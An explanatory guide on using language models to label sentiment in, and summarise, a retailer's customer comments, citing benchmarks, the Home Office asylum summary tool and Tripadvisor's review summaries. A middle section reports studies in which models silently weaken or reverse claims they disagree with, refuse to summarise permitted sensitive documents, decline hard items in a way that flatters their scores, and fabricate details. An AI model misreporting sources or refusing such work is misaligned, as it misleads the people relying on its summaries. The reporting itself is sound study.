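Informal spelling now has little effect on the accuracy of sentiment labels. *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis* (Wang and Dragut, 2024) compared sentences containing stretched words or repeated punctuation, such as "loooove" or "amazing!!!!!", with ordinary sentences from the same reviews. GPT-4, which is several generations old, was 86% accurate on both.

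The gap between widely used languages has also become small. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had French and Japanese scores within one percentage point of each other. The larger models rarely give an answer outside the list of labels. Among the Gemma 4 models that Cook and Song tested, the share of unusable answers fell from 0.22% for the smallest to 0.01% for the largest.

Sarcasm detection seems to be following the same trend, but there is less evidence. Gosai and colleagues give the example "Great, another 3-hour snooze-fest", where a cheerful word introduces an insult. SarcasmBench, a 2024 test, compared eleven large models with eight smaller ones, and *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the large models were worse at detecting sarcasm than small models trained for it.

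The Nepali test gives a more recent, indirect measure of how well models handle sarcasm. Baral and colleagues counted how often each model gave the opposite of the true sentiment, which they say often happens because of sarcasm. In one tweet, the writer says that girls have died without justice and sends their Children's Day wishes to the prime minister because the girls can no longer receive them. NepBERTa labelled it positive because of the words of greeting. The method based on word counts reversed the sentiment in 5.2% of sentences, NepBERTa in 0.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 0.4%. Strong models therefore seem to rarely misread obvious sarcasm. Subtler sarcasm may have been among the sentences dropped from the test because the two people labelling them disagreed.

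The retailer can look for any remaining sarcasm by searching the comments labelled positive for words such as "broken", "refund" and "again". This won't find every case, but it takes only a few minutes.

### What still goes wrong

In the French test, each of the three large models mislabelled only 2 of the 250 negative reviews but between 14 and 21 of the 250 positive ones. Most of the mislabelled positive reviews included a word such as "but", "problem" or "unfortunately", so the models could label a satisfied customer's review as negative if it mentioned one fault.

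This has a large effect on a count when most customers are happy. Suppose the retailer has 8,000 positive comments and 2,000 negative ones, and GPT-5.4 makes mistakes at the same rates as in the French test. It would mark 1,984 of the negative comments and 672 of the positive ones as negative. The retailer would report that 26.6% of comments were negative instead of 20%, even though the tool labelled 93% of them correctly. Checking with a second large model probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is likely to be biased in the same direction.

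But whether these are errors depends on what the retailer means by "negative". Rajiv and colleagues used star ratings as reference labels, so a four-star review that reports a fault counts as positive. Under the retailer's rule, any comment that reports a problem is negative, so some of the labels counted as errors would be correct.

A ready-made function can err in the other direction. In one of Snowflake's examples, a customer buys expensive leggings, finds a thread coming loose after wearing them twice and has no receipt. The function labels the comment "mixed", so a retailer that counted only "negative" labels would miss the complaint. The function's Snowflake reference page lists no argument for a custom labelling rule. The retailer could also count "mixed" as unhappy, or use a general row-by-row function that accepts a full instruction.

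**"Neutral" as a catch-all.** A neutral label can mean that the customer has no opinion ("Arrived Tuesday"), is mildly content ("It's fine") or has reported a fault without emotion, as with the earbud. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) found that the main causes of mistakes on messages and reviews about software were facts that imply something good or bad, and subjective judgement in the human labels.

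Adding a neutral option also makes the task harder. Tohidi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krugmann and Hartmann of more than 3,900 texts from 20 collections, in which accuracy was lower where the labels included neutral. The high scores in the Nepali test don't show that newer models have solved this, because most of the sentences that Baral and colleagues removed were ones that only one of the two people had labelled neutral.

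The retailer's rule avoids some of this because it is about problems rather than feelings. The prompt can also include separate labels for "no opinion" and "cannot tell". Someone should still read a sample of the comments labelled neutral, because complaints without emotional words are likely to be among them.

Sentiment tools can misread specialist vocabulary. A returns clerk might write "Unit DOA, RMA raised", meaning the product was dead on arrival and the customer is sending it back. General sentiment tools have often done poorly on software developers' messages for similar reasons, and tools built for one kind of developer text have done poorly on another. In tests that used GPT-3.5 and other older models, Alfayez and Binkhonain found that methods that need no labelled examples could match models trained on them, particularly when experts chose the label names.

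Newer models can probably interpret common abbreviations such as these, but they can't interpret the retailer's own product codes or staff shorthand, so the prompt should explain them. One line such as "RMA means the customer is returning a faulty item" may be enough.

**Dialect and less-resourced languages.** In parts of Scotland, "Driver was sound but the lamp's mince" means the driver was good but the lamp is rubbish. Tests of current models cover languages better than dialects, so it's hard to say how often a model would get this wrong. Tohidi and colleagues note that the same word can be positive in one Persian-speaking community and negative in another. *Small Wins Big* (2026) favours small trained models over the four open models it tests on sarcasm in text that mixes Hindi and English. The open models, which include Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are well behind the best current ones.

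The choice of model matters more in less-resourced languages. On the three-label Nepali test, macro-F1 ranged from 0.90 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that scored only slightly higher than the word-count method (0.77). Software settings can also reduce accuracy without any warning. The default settings of three small Nepali models deleted about 45% of the marks that the script adds to its letters, many of them vowel signs. When Baral and colleagues restored the marks, NepBERTa's score rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but another of the models got worse because its training text had lacked the marks.

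If the retailer sells in several countries, it should check each language separately, because an average dominated by English comments could hide a complete failure in a smaller market.

**Very short or truncated text.** "Fine." could be approval or resignation, and no model can tell which from the word alone. Truncation is worse because the label may look reasonable. If an export cuts "Lovely lamp, but it arrived nine days late in a crushed box" to "Lovely lamp", the model will correctly label the remaining text as positive.

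Wang and Dragut give a rough measure of the loss. In their test, GPT-4 was wrong about 14% of the time when it predicted from a single sentence whether the whole text was positive or negative. Most of the texts were reviews with clear star ratings. A newer model might do a little better, but some of the sentences didn't show the text's overall sentiment.

Before labelling any comments, the retailer can check for truncation by counting the characters in each one. If several hundred are exactly 255 characters long, a system has probably cut them off at that length, and the full text may still exist elsewhere.

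**Prompt wording.** A capable model can score poorly if the prompt doesn't state the task and the allowed labels. Pecher and colleagues tested a small 2024 model, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, on sentences from film reviews. With ten prompts that gave no instructions, its accuracy averaged 14%, because it often wrote text that contained no usable label. With ten prompts that stated the task and the allowed labels, it averaged 91%, and accuracy typically varied by only about one percentage point between prompts.

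Labelled examples in the prompt also help. When the researchers read the label from the token probabilities instead of the text, adding two labelled examples of each kind to the bare prompts raised average accuracy from 85% to 95% and cut the typical variation between prompts from 4 points to 0.4. The retailer could add a few of its own labelled comments, ideally including a mixed one and one that reports a fault without emotion.

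Many individual labels can change even when accuracy hardly moves. Cook and Song compared models' free answers with answers that software forced into a fixed data format. On film-review sentences, forcing the format corrected 7.5% of Qwen3 14B's labels and made 8.9% wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but at least 16% of the labels changed. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, forcing the format corrected 1.5% of the labels and made 0.8% wrong.

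Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that rewording a prompt can still change the labels 2026 models give. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. After each of three rewordings that kept every definition the same, only 84% to 89% of the labels matched the originals. At that rate, about 1,100 to 1,600 of the retailer's 10,000 comments would change label. Sentiment is probably easier to judge than exposure to automation, so the real number may be lower. A retailer that improves its prompt halfway through the year should still relabel the earlier comments before comparing quarters.

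**Different answers on repeated runs.** Many tools have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) recommends setting it near zero when answers need to be repeatable. This reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a model labelling the outcomes of scientific questions at temperature zero gave the same label on 93% to 97% of items when rerun. At a similar rate, 300 to 700 of the retailer's 10,000 comments would get a different label on a second run.

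The negative share may still barely change. If 250 comments changed to negative and 200 changed from negative, the share would rise by only half a percentage point, which is within the retailer's one-point limit for trends. But 200 customers whose comments counted as complaints on Monday would be missing from Tuesday's list.

Another remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common label. This should make the labels more consistent, but may not make them more accurate. When Cook and Song took the majority of ten answers, average accuracy was 72.4%, the same as with a single answer. A model that mislabels a comment usually gives it the same wrong label each time, so the retailer would pay for ten runs and most of the errors would remain.

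It is simpler to label each comment once, save the label beside it and calculate every chart from the saved labels. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested a version of this by repeatedly asking Claude Opus 4.8 about the same 1,000 pieces of customer feedback. When the system used stored labels for each piece, any theme that appeared in two runs had the same count in both. The retailer should store the prompt, the model's name and the date with the labels, so that anyone who later finds a different figure can tell whether the customers or the method changed.

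## Summaries of a single ticket, call or document

A sentiment label helps the retailer's agents decide which ticket to open first, but they still have to find out what happened. A ticket can hold a dozen messages, so an agent taking it over would rather read a four-sentence summary. Most of what current models write in these summaries is accurate, but the errors are hard to spot because false sentences read just like true ones.

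### Why a model adds things

A model summarises a ticket by predicting how a text continues. The ticket makes its own words and facts more likely to appear, but the model can still produce others. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp and the summary so far reads "The customer reports that the base arrived cracked and". Customers in the complaints the model learned from often attached photos or asked for their money back, so the model may complete the sentence with one of those actions even if this customer did neither.

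The model produces the supported and unsupported words in a summary by the same process, so both have the same fluent, confident style.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of fabrication by whether they arise in the data a model learns from, in its training, or when it writes an answer. They trace many errors to the data, because models learn which things tend to occur together, whether or not those things are true in a given case. In one example they cite, GPT-3, an early model, received incomplete clinical information and made up fluent prescriptions.

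The model can make the same mistake when a ticket leaves out a detail. If the customer never mentions a guarantee, the model may still write that "the lamp is under its two-year guarantee", because many lamps are. Even if the statement is true, it is a fabrication, because nothing in the ticket supports it. An agent who relies on it could promise a repair that the retailer doesn't offer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training can also reward guessing. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "the text doesn't say", a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "the text doesn't say". Training on those scores favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would earn an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, so "the text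 doesn't say" would score higher.

The retailer can accidentally create a similar pressure. A summary form with boxes for order date, cause of damage and action promised can lead the model to fill all three, even when the information is missing. The form should allow "not stated" in every box.

### Six errors in one ticket

Here is an invented ticket:

"I bought two desk lamps and one arrived with a cracked base. Your agent said the courier had probably dropped it. I don't want a refund, just a new base. Also, the plug on that lamp gets warm after about an hour. That may be normal, but I've stopped using it."

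A faithful summary might read: "One of two desk lamps arrived with a cracked base. The customer wants a new base, not a refund. The plug on that lamp gets warm after about an hour, and the customer has stopped using it." The table shows six ways a summary could be wrong.

| Error | Faulty summary | What the customer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "The customer sent photos of the damage." | Nothing about photos |
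| Wrong number | "The plug gets warm after ten minutes." | It takes about an hour |
| Wrong speaker | "The customer thinks the courier dropped the lamp." | The agent suggested this |
| Lost negation or hedge | "The customer wants a refund." | "I don't want a refund" |
| Overgeneralisation | "The lamps arrived damaged." | One of the two did |
| Omission | No sentence about the plug | The plug gets warm |

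Some of these errors are easy to catch. An agent who looks for the photos will find none, and anyone can search the ticket for "ten". A lost hedge is harder to notice. If the summary omits "probably" and reads "The courier dropped the lamp", the retailer might bill the courier based on an agent's guess.

The omission could do the most harm. The agent would post a new base to a customer whose lamp may have a dangerous plug. Every sentence in the summary could be true, so checking each one against the ticket would not reveal what was left out. Only someone who reads the whole ticket, or already knows to ask about safety, would notice.

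Call summaries have an extra source of error because the model reads a transcript, which another program usually made. If that program attributes the agent's words to the customer, the summary can match the transcript and still be wrong about the call.

### How often summaries contain errors

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting fabrications, publicly ranks AI models by how often their summaries contain fabrications. It rebuilt the ranking in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as medicine, law, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model must summarise every article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information given and making no inferences. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as containing a fabrication.

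The best model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, at 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, reached 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were also above 10%.

These are all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They may do worse because they draw conclusions, which the instruction doesn't allow. For example, if an article gives a company's sales for two years, a model might add that business is improving. That counts as an error under Vectara's rules, but many readers would not mind it, so a rate of 13.6% doesn't mean that one summary in seven would mislead somebody.

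Vectara also has a commercial reason to publish high rates, and its detector can make mistakes, as a later section on automatic checkers explains. The models in these results are about a year old, so their ranking is a poor guide to which one to buy today.

Two broader patterns are probably more durable. Error rates rose with the length of the article and were higher for complex texts, such as a technical manual, than for simple ones, such as a personal account of panic attacks. A one-paragraph complaint is therefore easier to summarise accurately than a ticket with twelve messages, three product codes and a pasted error log.

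Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested finished products instead of bare models. They had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet each summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model then compared every summary sentence with the original article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

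The researchers also examined 90 summaries, containing 880 sentences, more closely. Entirely made-up content was rare. Most of the inaccuracies came from loose rewording or from background that the tool had added. The source article supported 88.3% of sentences in Edge's summaries but only 76.6% in Chrome's.

Vectara counts faulty summaries, whereas Xia and colleagues count faulty sentences, and the two measures can make the same tool look very different. The 90 summaries averaged about ten sentences each. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the source, and errors fall independently, the chance that a summary contains at least one is

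1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

If 2.5% of summary sentences contradict the source and errors are independent, about 10% of four-sentence ticket summaries will contain a contradiction, as will about 20% of nine-sentence summaries. Errors probably cluster in difficult texts, which would make the real figures for whole summaries lower. A vendor could still advertise that 97.5% of its sentences contradict nothing, while a critic of the same product complained that one in five of its longer summaries contains a contradiction. The retailer should ask whether a vendor has measured errors per sentence or per summary.

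### The Home Office's interview summaries

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, now uses its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in daily work. The tool condenses the transcript of a single asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who will decide the claim. It runs on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in these decisions.

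The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Sixty officials used the tool in the first trial and 45 in the second. In each trial, 15 others worked without it. Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed 9% for inaccurate or missing information.

Officials who received the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Reviewers who sampled decisions from both groups found similar quality and blamed none of the faulty decisions on the tool. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the trial couldn't show how officials handle a bad one.

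The tool saved time, but users had reservations about it. Only 26 people answered the survey after the first trial. Of those, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. The designers had left out references to the relevant parts of the transcript to keep the trial simple, and some officials said this reduced the time they saved.

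The evaluation recommended fixing any limitations before a full launch and monitoring the tool continuously in the early stages. The tool went live on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament the next day, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback.

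Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The remaining 19 appear in neither count. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them failed again. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (Electronic Immigration Network) reports that the group gives two failure rates, 22% at the first stage and 15% at the second (30 of the original 203).

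Both rates are higher than the 9% from the trial, but the specialists applied a different test. In the trial, they removed summaries for inaccurate or missing information. In live use, Illingworth explains, a summary fails if the specialists find it useless for understanding the case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on omissions alone can't fail a summary. A readable, accurate summary that never mentioned the claimant's imprisonment could therefore pass. The 22% may understate omissions, and it doesn't prove that the tool got worse after the trial.

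Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of cases, a figure based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. That share matters less than it seems for measuring the failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true first-stage rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000.

The small share matters much more for protecting claimants. During the trial, a specialist stopped every bad summary the checks found, but now almost nobody checks a summary before the official reads it. If all of those 70,000 cases had a summary and 15% to 22% of the summaries failed, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 bad ones would have reached officials.

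The main remaining safeguard is the rule that officials read everything. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials don't have to check the summary against the original. Both can be true, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent on the transcript, and concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, since a good overview can help someone read a long document faster. But a careful comparison would use up some of the time saved, so busy officials have a reason to skip it.

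Officials can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was anywhere near the sample's, thousands of bad summaries must have gone unreported. Few complaints would therefore not be evidence that the retailer's own summaries are fine.

Claimants could catch many of the errors, because they know what they told the interviewer. They can correct the interview record, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it uses AI. The Home Office says the tools only help officials find their way around interview records and policy information and do not make decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections.

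No published evidence so far links a wrong asylum decision to a faulty summary. A newer model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it wouldn't add the missing references or let claimants see what the tool wrote about them. The retailer can easily do both. It can link each sentence of a summary to the message it came from, and begin its first reply with "This is what we've understood", so that a customer can correct a summary that wrongly says they asked for a refund.

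### Softened complaints and unequal treatment

A summary can describe the events accurately but lose the customer's anger. Xia and colleagues tested browser tools that summarise articles. The tools toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed any, and added anger to 2% of those that didn't. A separate program that detects negative language marked 49% of the original articles as negative, but only 35% to 38% of their summaries, depending on the browser.

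Complaints differ from news articles, but summarising an angry ticket probably softens its tone in much the same way. The retailer should therefore label sentiment using the customers' own words. If it labelled summaries instead, it could report fewer unhappy customers than it has.

A model may also change a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which fitted the models' existing knowledge or values in one version and conflicted with them in the other. The researchers then calculated a gap for each model:

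gap = share of agreeable documents reported faithfully − share of disagreeable documents reported faithfully

When simply asked for a summary, every model reported agreeable documents faithfully more often than disagreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully but only 67% of the disagreeable ones. Larger models usually had bigger gaps than smaller ones from the same family, so buying a stronger model may not help.

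The models failed in different ways, some much easier to notice than others. Claude refused to summarise 47% of documents containing unsafe or socially sensitive claims that it disagreed with, which an agent would see at once. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 47% of such documents, so a reader would think the author had claimed the opposite.

Much of the gap appeared during the later training that makes models safe and helpful. Tulu 3's gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during one common stage, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn at this stage that repeating a harmful claim is a worse mistake than misreporting a document. When they retrained a small model without the safety examples, its faithfulness on unsafe or sensitive documents was 7.5 points higher after the same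 stage, but its safety scores fell sharply.

The researchers designed these documents to provoke the problem by presenting each claim as the finding of a large study. They also tested 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models misreported between 37% and 46% of these posts, mostly by weakening the claim, while outright reversals almost disappeared.

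Most of the retailer's tickets, such as complaints about late parcels, don't contradict anything a model has learned. But if a customer writes, "Your air purifier gave my daughter asthma," the model might reduce this to "The customer has concerns about air quality." The retailer needs to know about the allegation, whether or not it is true. If a person already reads every ticket that mentions heat, smoke or injury, the retailer should add illness to that list.

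A tool may also soften some people's words more than others'. In the browser study, Edge toned down the political slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no such difference. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% versus 23% on average). Xia and colleagues suggest that this second difference may come from how journalists express praise and criticism rather than from bias in the tools.

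That doubt arises whenever a test compares summaries of different texts. The Home Office trial also had too few cases to test every characteristic. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality.

For a cleaner test, the retailer could copy 200 tickets, change only "Mr" to "Mrs" and the first name to match, and summarise both versions. It would then count how often each set of summaries includes the customer's request and any safety complaint. Because a model's wording varies from run to run, the retailer should also summarise the unchanged tickets twice. If those two runs differ as much as the "Mr" and "Mrs" versions do, the test has found no sign of unequal treatment.

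### What protective instructions achieve

Many users add a line such as "Use only this text" or "Don't make anything up". This is easy to try, but it doesn't eliminate fabrication. Every model in Vectara's ranking received a similar instruction, and several still fabricated information in more than 10% of their summaries.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect of such a warning in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They hid invented facts in very long passages of Balzac's fiction and asked four models about them, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told the model to say when the text held no answer. The table shows the share of stated facts each model found and its score for avoiding fabrication, where 100% means it made nothing up.

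| Model | Facts found: ordinary prompt | Facts found: with warning | Avoiding fabrication: ordinary prompt | Avoiding fabrication: with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |

The warning made ChatGPT-5-mini much less likely to invent an answer, but also more likely to say it didn't know when the answer was in the passage. With the longest passages it could handle, about 272,000 tokens, the warning reduced the share of facts it found from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek also fabricated less, with almost no such drop, and the other two models barely changed.

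These questions were about enormous texts, so the loss on an ordinary ticket is probably smaller. But the same trade-off could affect a summary. A model that has become too cautious might leave out the warm plug because the customer added that it "may be normal".

A cautious model may also refuse to summarise a text. Vectara's prompt gives models a set sentence to use when they can't summarise an article, and the company leaves those refusals out of the fabrication rate, so a model could look more accurate by declining the hardest articles. To guard against this, Vectara publishes how often each model answers, and its list of the 25 best includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time. At that minimum, a retailer with 10,000 tickets could still have 500 without a summary, and those might well be the longest and most complicated.

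Telling models to be faithful can also make some of them less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report the source faithfully and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. The typical model improved by 8.8 points, but five got worse. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had often handled dubious claims well by reporting them accurately and adding a separate disclaimer. The new instruction banned the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26 points on one group of sensitive documents.

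The retailer's instruction should therefore give the model a way to express doubt. It might read: "Summarise this ticket using only the messages below. Report what the customer claims even if it seems mistaken, and put any doubts in a separate note. Keep words such as 'not', 'probably' and 'may'. Always include any mention of heat, smoke, injury or illness. If the messages don't give the order date or the customer's request, write 'not stated'. After each sentence, give the number of the message it comes from."

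The retailer needs to test whether this will help a particular model, because nobody can tell from the wording alone. It can run the old and new instructions on the same 50 tickets and have someone who has read those tickets count invented details, missing facts and refusals separately. If the summaries written with the new instruction contain five fewer invented details but omit eight more safety complaints, the retailer should keep the old one.

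## Summaries drawn from many comments at once

An agent can check the summary of a ticket by reading the ticket, but a manager checking a summary of 10,000 comments would need about 28 hours to read them all, at ten seconds each. Such a summary may also make claims about the whole column, such as "Most customers were happy with delivery". A model can write that sentence without having counted anything, but checking it requires counting, whereas "The customer wants a new base" can be checked against a single message.

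### Counts hidden in prose

*EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in summaries that Snowflake's database produces in real use into logical types. It also presents a system for checking such claims, which a later section covers. In the table, n is the number of comments a claim is about, and c is the number that fit its description. The examples are invented.

| Type of claim | Example from the retailer | True if |
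|---|---|---|
| At least one | "Some customers received the wrong lamp." | c is 1 or more |
| All, or none | "No customer reported an injury." | c equals n (all) or 0 (none) |
| A number | "At least a dozen customers said a charger overheats." | c is 12 or more |
| A proportion | "Most customers were happy with delivery." | c ÷ n is above one half |
| A rank | "Late delivery was the top complaint." | No other complaint has a higher count |
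| Nested | "Every shop had multiple complaints about queues." | c is 2 or more in each shop |

One comment about a wrong lamp proves the "some" claim, so a reader can check it with a quick search. The claim that no comment mentions an injury is much harder to support, because one comment could disprove it and confirming it means reading all 10,000. A tool that skipped 500 comments can't support that claim, but the sentence looks as safe as the others.

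A claim can be true under these definitions and still mislead. Lee and colleagues translate "multiple complaints" as at least two, so the phrase would be accurate for a shop with 3,000 comments and only two complaints about queues. A manager reading it might picture a serious problem. The retailer should ask for the number of complaints instead.

Rankings are ambiguous when the groups differ in size. For example, if the Leeds shop has 90 delivery complaints among 1,000 comments and the Perth shop has 45 among 300, Leeds has more complaints but Perth has the higher complaint rate, at 15% against 9%. A summary that names "the worst shop for delivery" is based on one of these measures, but usually doesn't specify which.

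### What merging does to a count

Snowflake's AI_AGG takes notes on each batch of comments and merges the notes. It keeps no running total, so the final model has to estimate how common a complaint is from the wording of the notes.

Suppose the retailer's comments, sorted by product, fill 13 batches. Each batch contains 40 complaints about late delivery, 520 in total. Three batches also contain 250 complaints each about a desk that arrives without its screws, 750 in total. Late delivery might appear in the notes 13 times and missing screws three times. A model merging those notes could easily rank late delivery as the top complaint, even though 230 more comments were about the screws.

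Shuffling the rows first would spread the screw complaints to about 58 per batch, compared with 40 for delivery. The notes would then be more likely to show the right order, although the model would still be estimating.

Striking comments can also take up more of a summary than they should. A 300-word account of a charger scorching a bedside table gives the model much more to note than thirty comments that read "late again". If the model writes "customers describe burns", a reader will assume that several customers did.

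A comment's position may also affect the summary. AI_AGG merges its notes whenever they grow too large, so notes from early batches can go through more merges than notes from the last batch, with more chances for details to be lost. But themes from early batches may also become the categories used to group all later comments. The retailer can check for both effects by summarising the same column three times in its original order and three times shuffled. If the top complaint changes only when the rows are shuffled, the order is affecting the summary.

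Repetition is easier to fix. One angry customer may paste the same complaint into six surveys, and an export may contain the same row twice. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that fake reviews have a similar effect on shopping sites. They tend to praise general merits, which then look like common themes. They are also more positive than real reviews. The retailer should remove duplicate rows and keep a customer number beside each comment, so it can count people as well as comments.

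The evidence is mixed on whether asking the model to count before it writes helps. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many texts were on each side and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. Each set contained only 8 product reviews or 30 political tweets. On a measure of how far the summary's balance of opinion strayed from the source, GPT-4o mini improved from 30.8 to 27.3, while Llama 3 8B worsened from 28.0 to 33.9. These are old models, and a current one should have no trouble counting eight reviews. Counting thousands while also writing prose is much harder, and a spreadsheet formula can do the counting without error.

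### Finding the topics first

Wayfair, the online furniture seller, extracts topics from its reviews before writing anything about them. Boytsov and colleagues describe the process in four steps.

1. A model reads each review separately and lists up to five aspects, such as comfort or assembly, with a positive, negative or mixed label for each.
2. The model maps rare aspect names to broader ones and leaves common names alone. In the data Wayfair released, this reduced 178,054 names to 19,014.
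3. The system counts the aspects for each product and keeps the five most frequent. It then picks up to 200 reviews that mention them, drawing more from the opinions that occur more often.
4. The model writes a summary of 300 to 500 characters from those aspects and reviews.

The third step deals with the problem of the missing screws. The system chooses topics by counting them across all the reviews, so it doesn't matter how many batches mention each one. The sample also roughly preserves the balance of opinion. If a third of the remarks about assembly are complaints, about a third of the sampled ones should be too.

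Boytsov and colleagues report that trained staff compared the summaries of 341 products with the original reviews, about 50,000 in all. The staff found no errors in 285 summaries, or 84%. Another 33 had a minor problem: 12 misdescribed one aspect and 21 left one out. Fifteen had a serious problem, such as misdescribing several aspects or exaggerating how customers felt overall. The other eight summaries are missing from the published counts, but the 84% holds even if all eight had errors, because it is a share of all 341.

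The distinction between minor and serious errors is less reliable. Three people first judged a tenth of the summaries, and at least two of them chose the same category only 70% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about how serious an error was. They then refined the definitions, and one person judged each remaining summary.

Wayfair used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is several generations old, so a current model might do better. But Wayfair's task was easier than the retailer's. Each product had about 147 reviews on average, all about that one item, whereas the retailer has 10,000 comments about everything it sells. The staff judged how well each summary covered a product's aspects, so a summary could probably pass even if it left out a rare safety complaint outside the five most frequent aspects.

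### Comments the tool never read

The limit of 200 reviews per product is sensible for Wayfair, because a random sample is good enough to show what is common. If 10% of the retailer's customers complain about delivery, a random sample of 200 comments will usually contain between about 12 and 28 such complaints. Rare problems are different. Suppose 13 of the 10,000 comments report an overheating charger. The chance that a sample of 200 includes none of them is

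0.98¹³, or about 77%.

A summary based on that sample would most likely omit the charger, however good the model was. Telling the model to list every safety problem would not help, because it can only list problems in the comments it receives.

Age limits have a similar effect. Tripadvisor told the British consumer organisation Which? that its hotel summaries use the previous 12 months of reviews and that it updates them monthly. Wayfair writes a new summary only once new reviews reach 10% of the existing total. A lamp with 300 reviews would need 30 more before its summary changed, so a fault that began last week could be missing from the summary for some time.

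These two companies have explained their limits, but a general-purpose tool may not show how much of a column it has read. The retailer can test this by adding three invented comments to a copy of its data, one about a purple umbrella near the top, one about a brass kettle in the middle and one about a tartan rug near the end, then asking the tool to list every product that customers mention. If the kettle and the rug are missing, the tool probably stopped early or lost them while merging, so its "no customer reported" claims are unreliable.

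### Rare dangers and flattering summaries

A tool that summarises common themes can process every comment and still leave out the most important one. In 2026 Which? compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries with the reviews beneath them. The summary for one five-star hotel in Cape Verde described its cleanliness as "spotless". In March the hotel's reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. Of the 32 one- and two-star reviews posted between December and April, 14 reported that someone in the party had become seriously ill.

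At another hotel, several guests described sexual harassment by male staff. The summary described the service as "friendly". Its closest reference to the allegations was a mention of lapses "noted by a few", which a reader would more likely take to mean something like slow service.

Tripadvisor told Which? that its system highlights what reviewers mention most often, so a serious but relatively rare issue may not appear as a main theme. The same explanation applies to any tool of this kind. Tripadvisor rejected the investigation's premise. In the full reply that Which? published, it said the summaries aren't meant to replace reviews, users can click through to the quotes behind them, and it automatically removes summaries for places with warnings about death, drugging or sexual assault.

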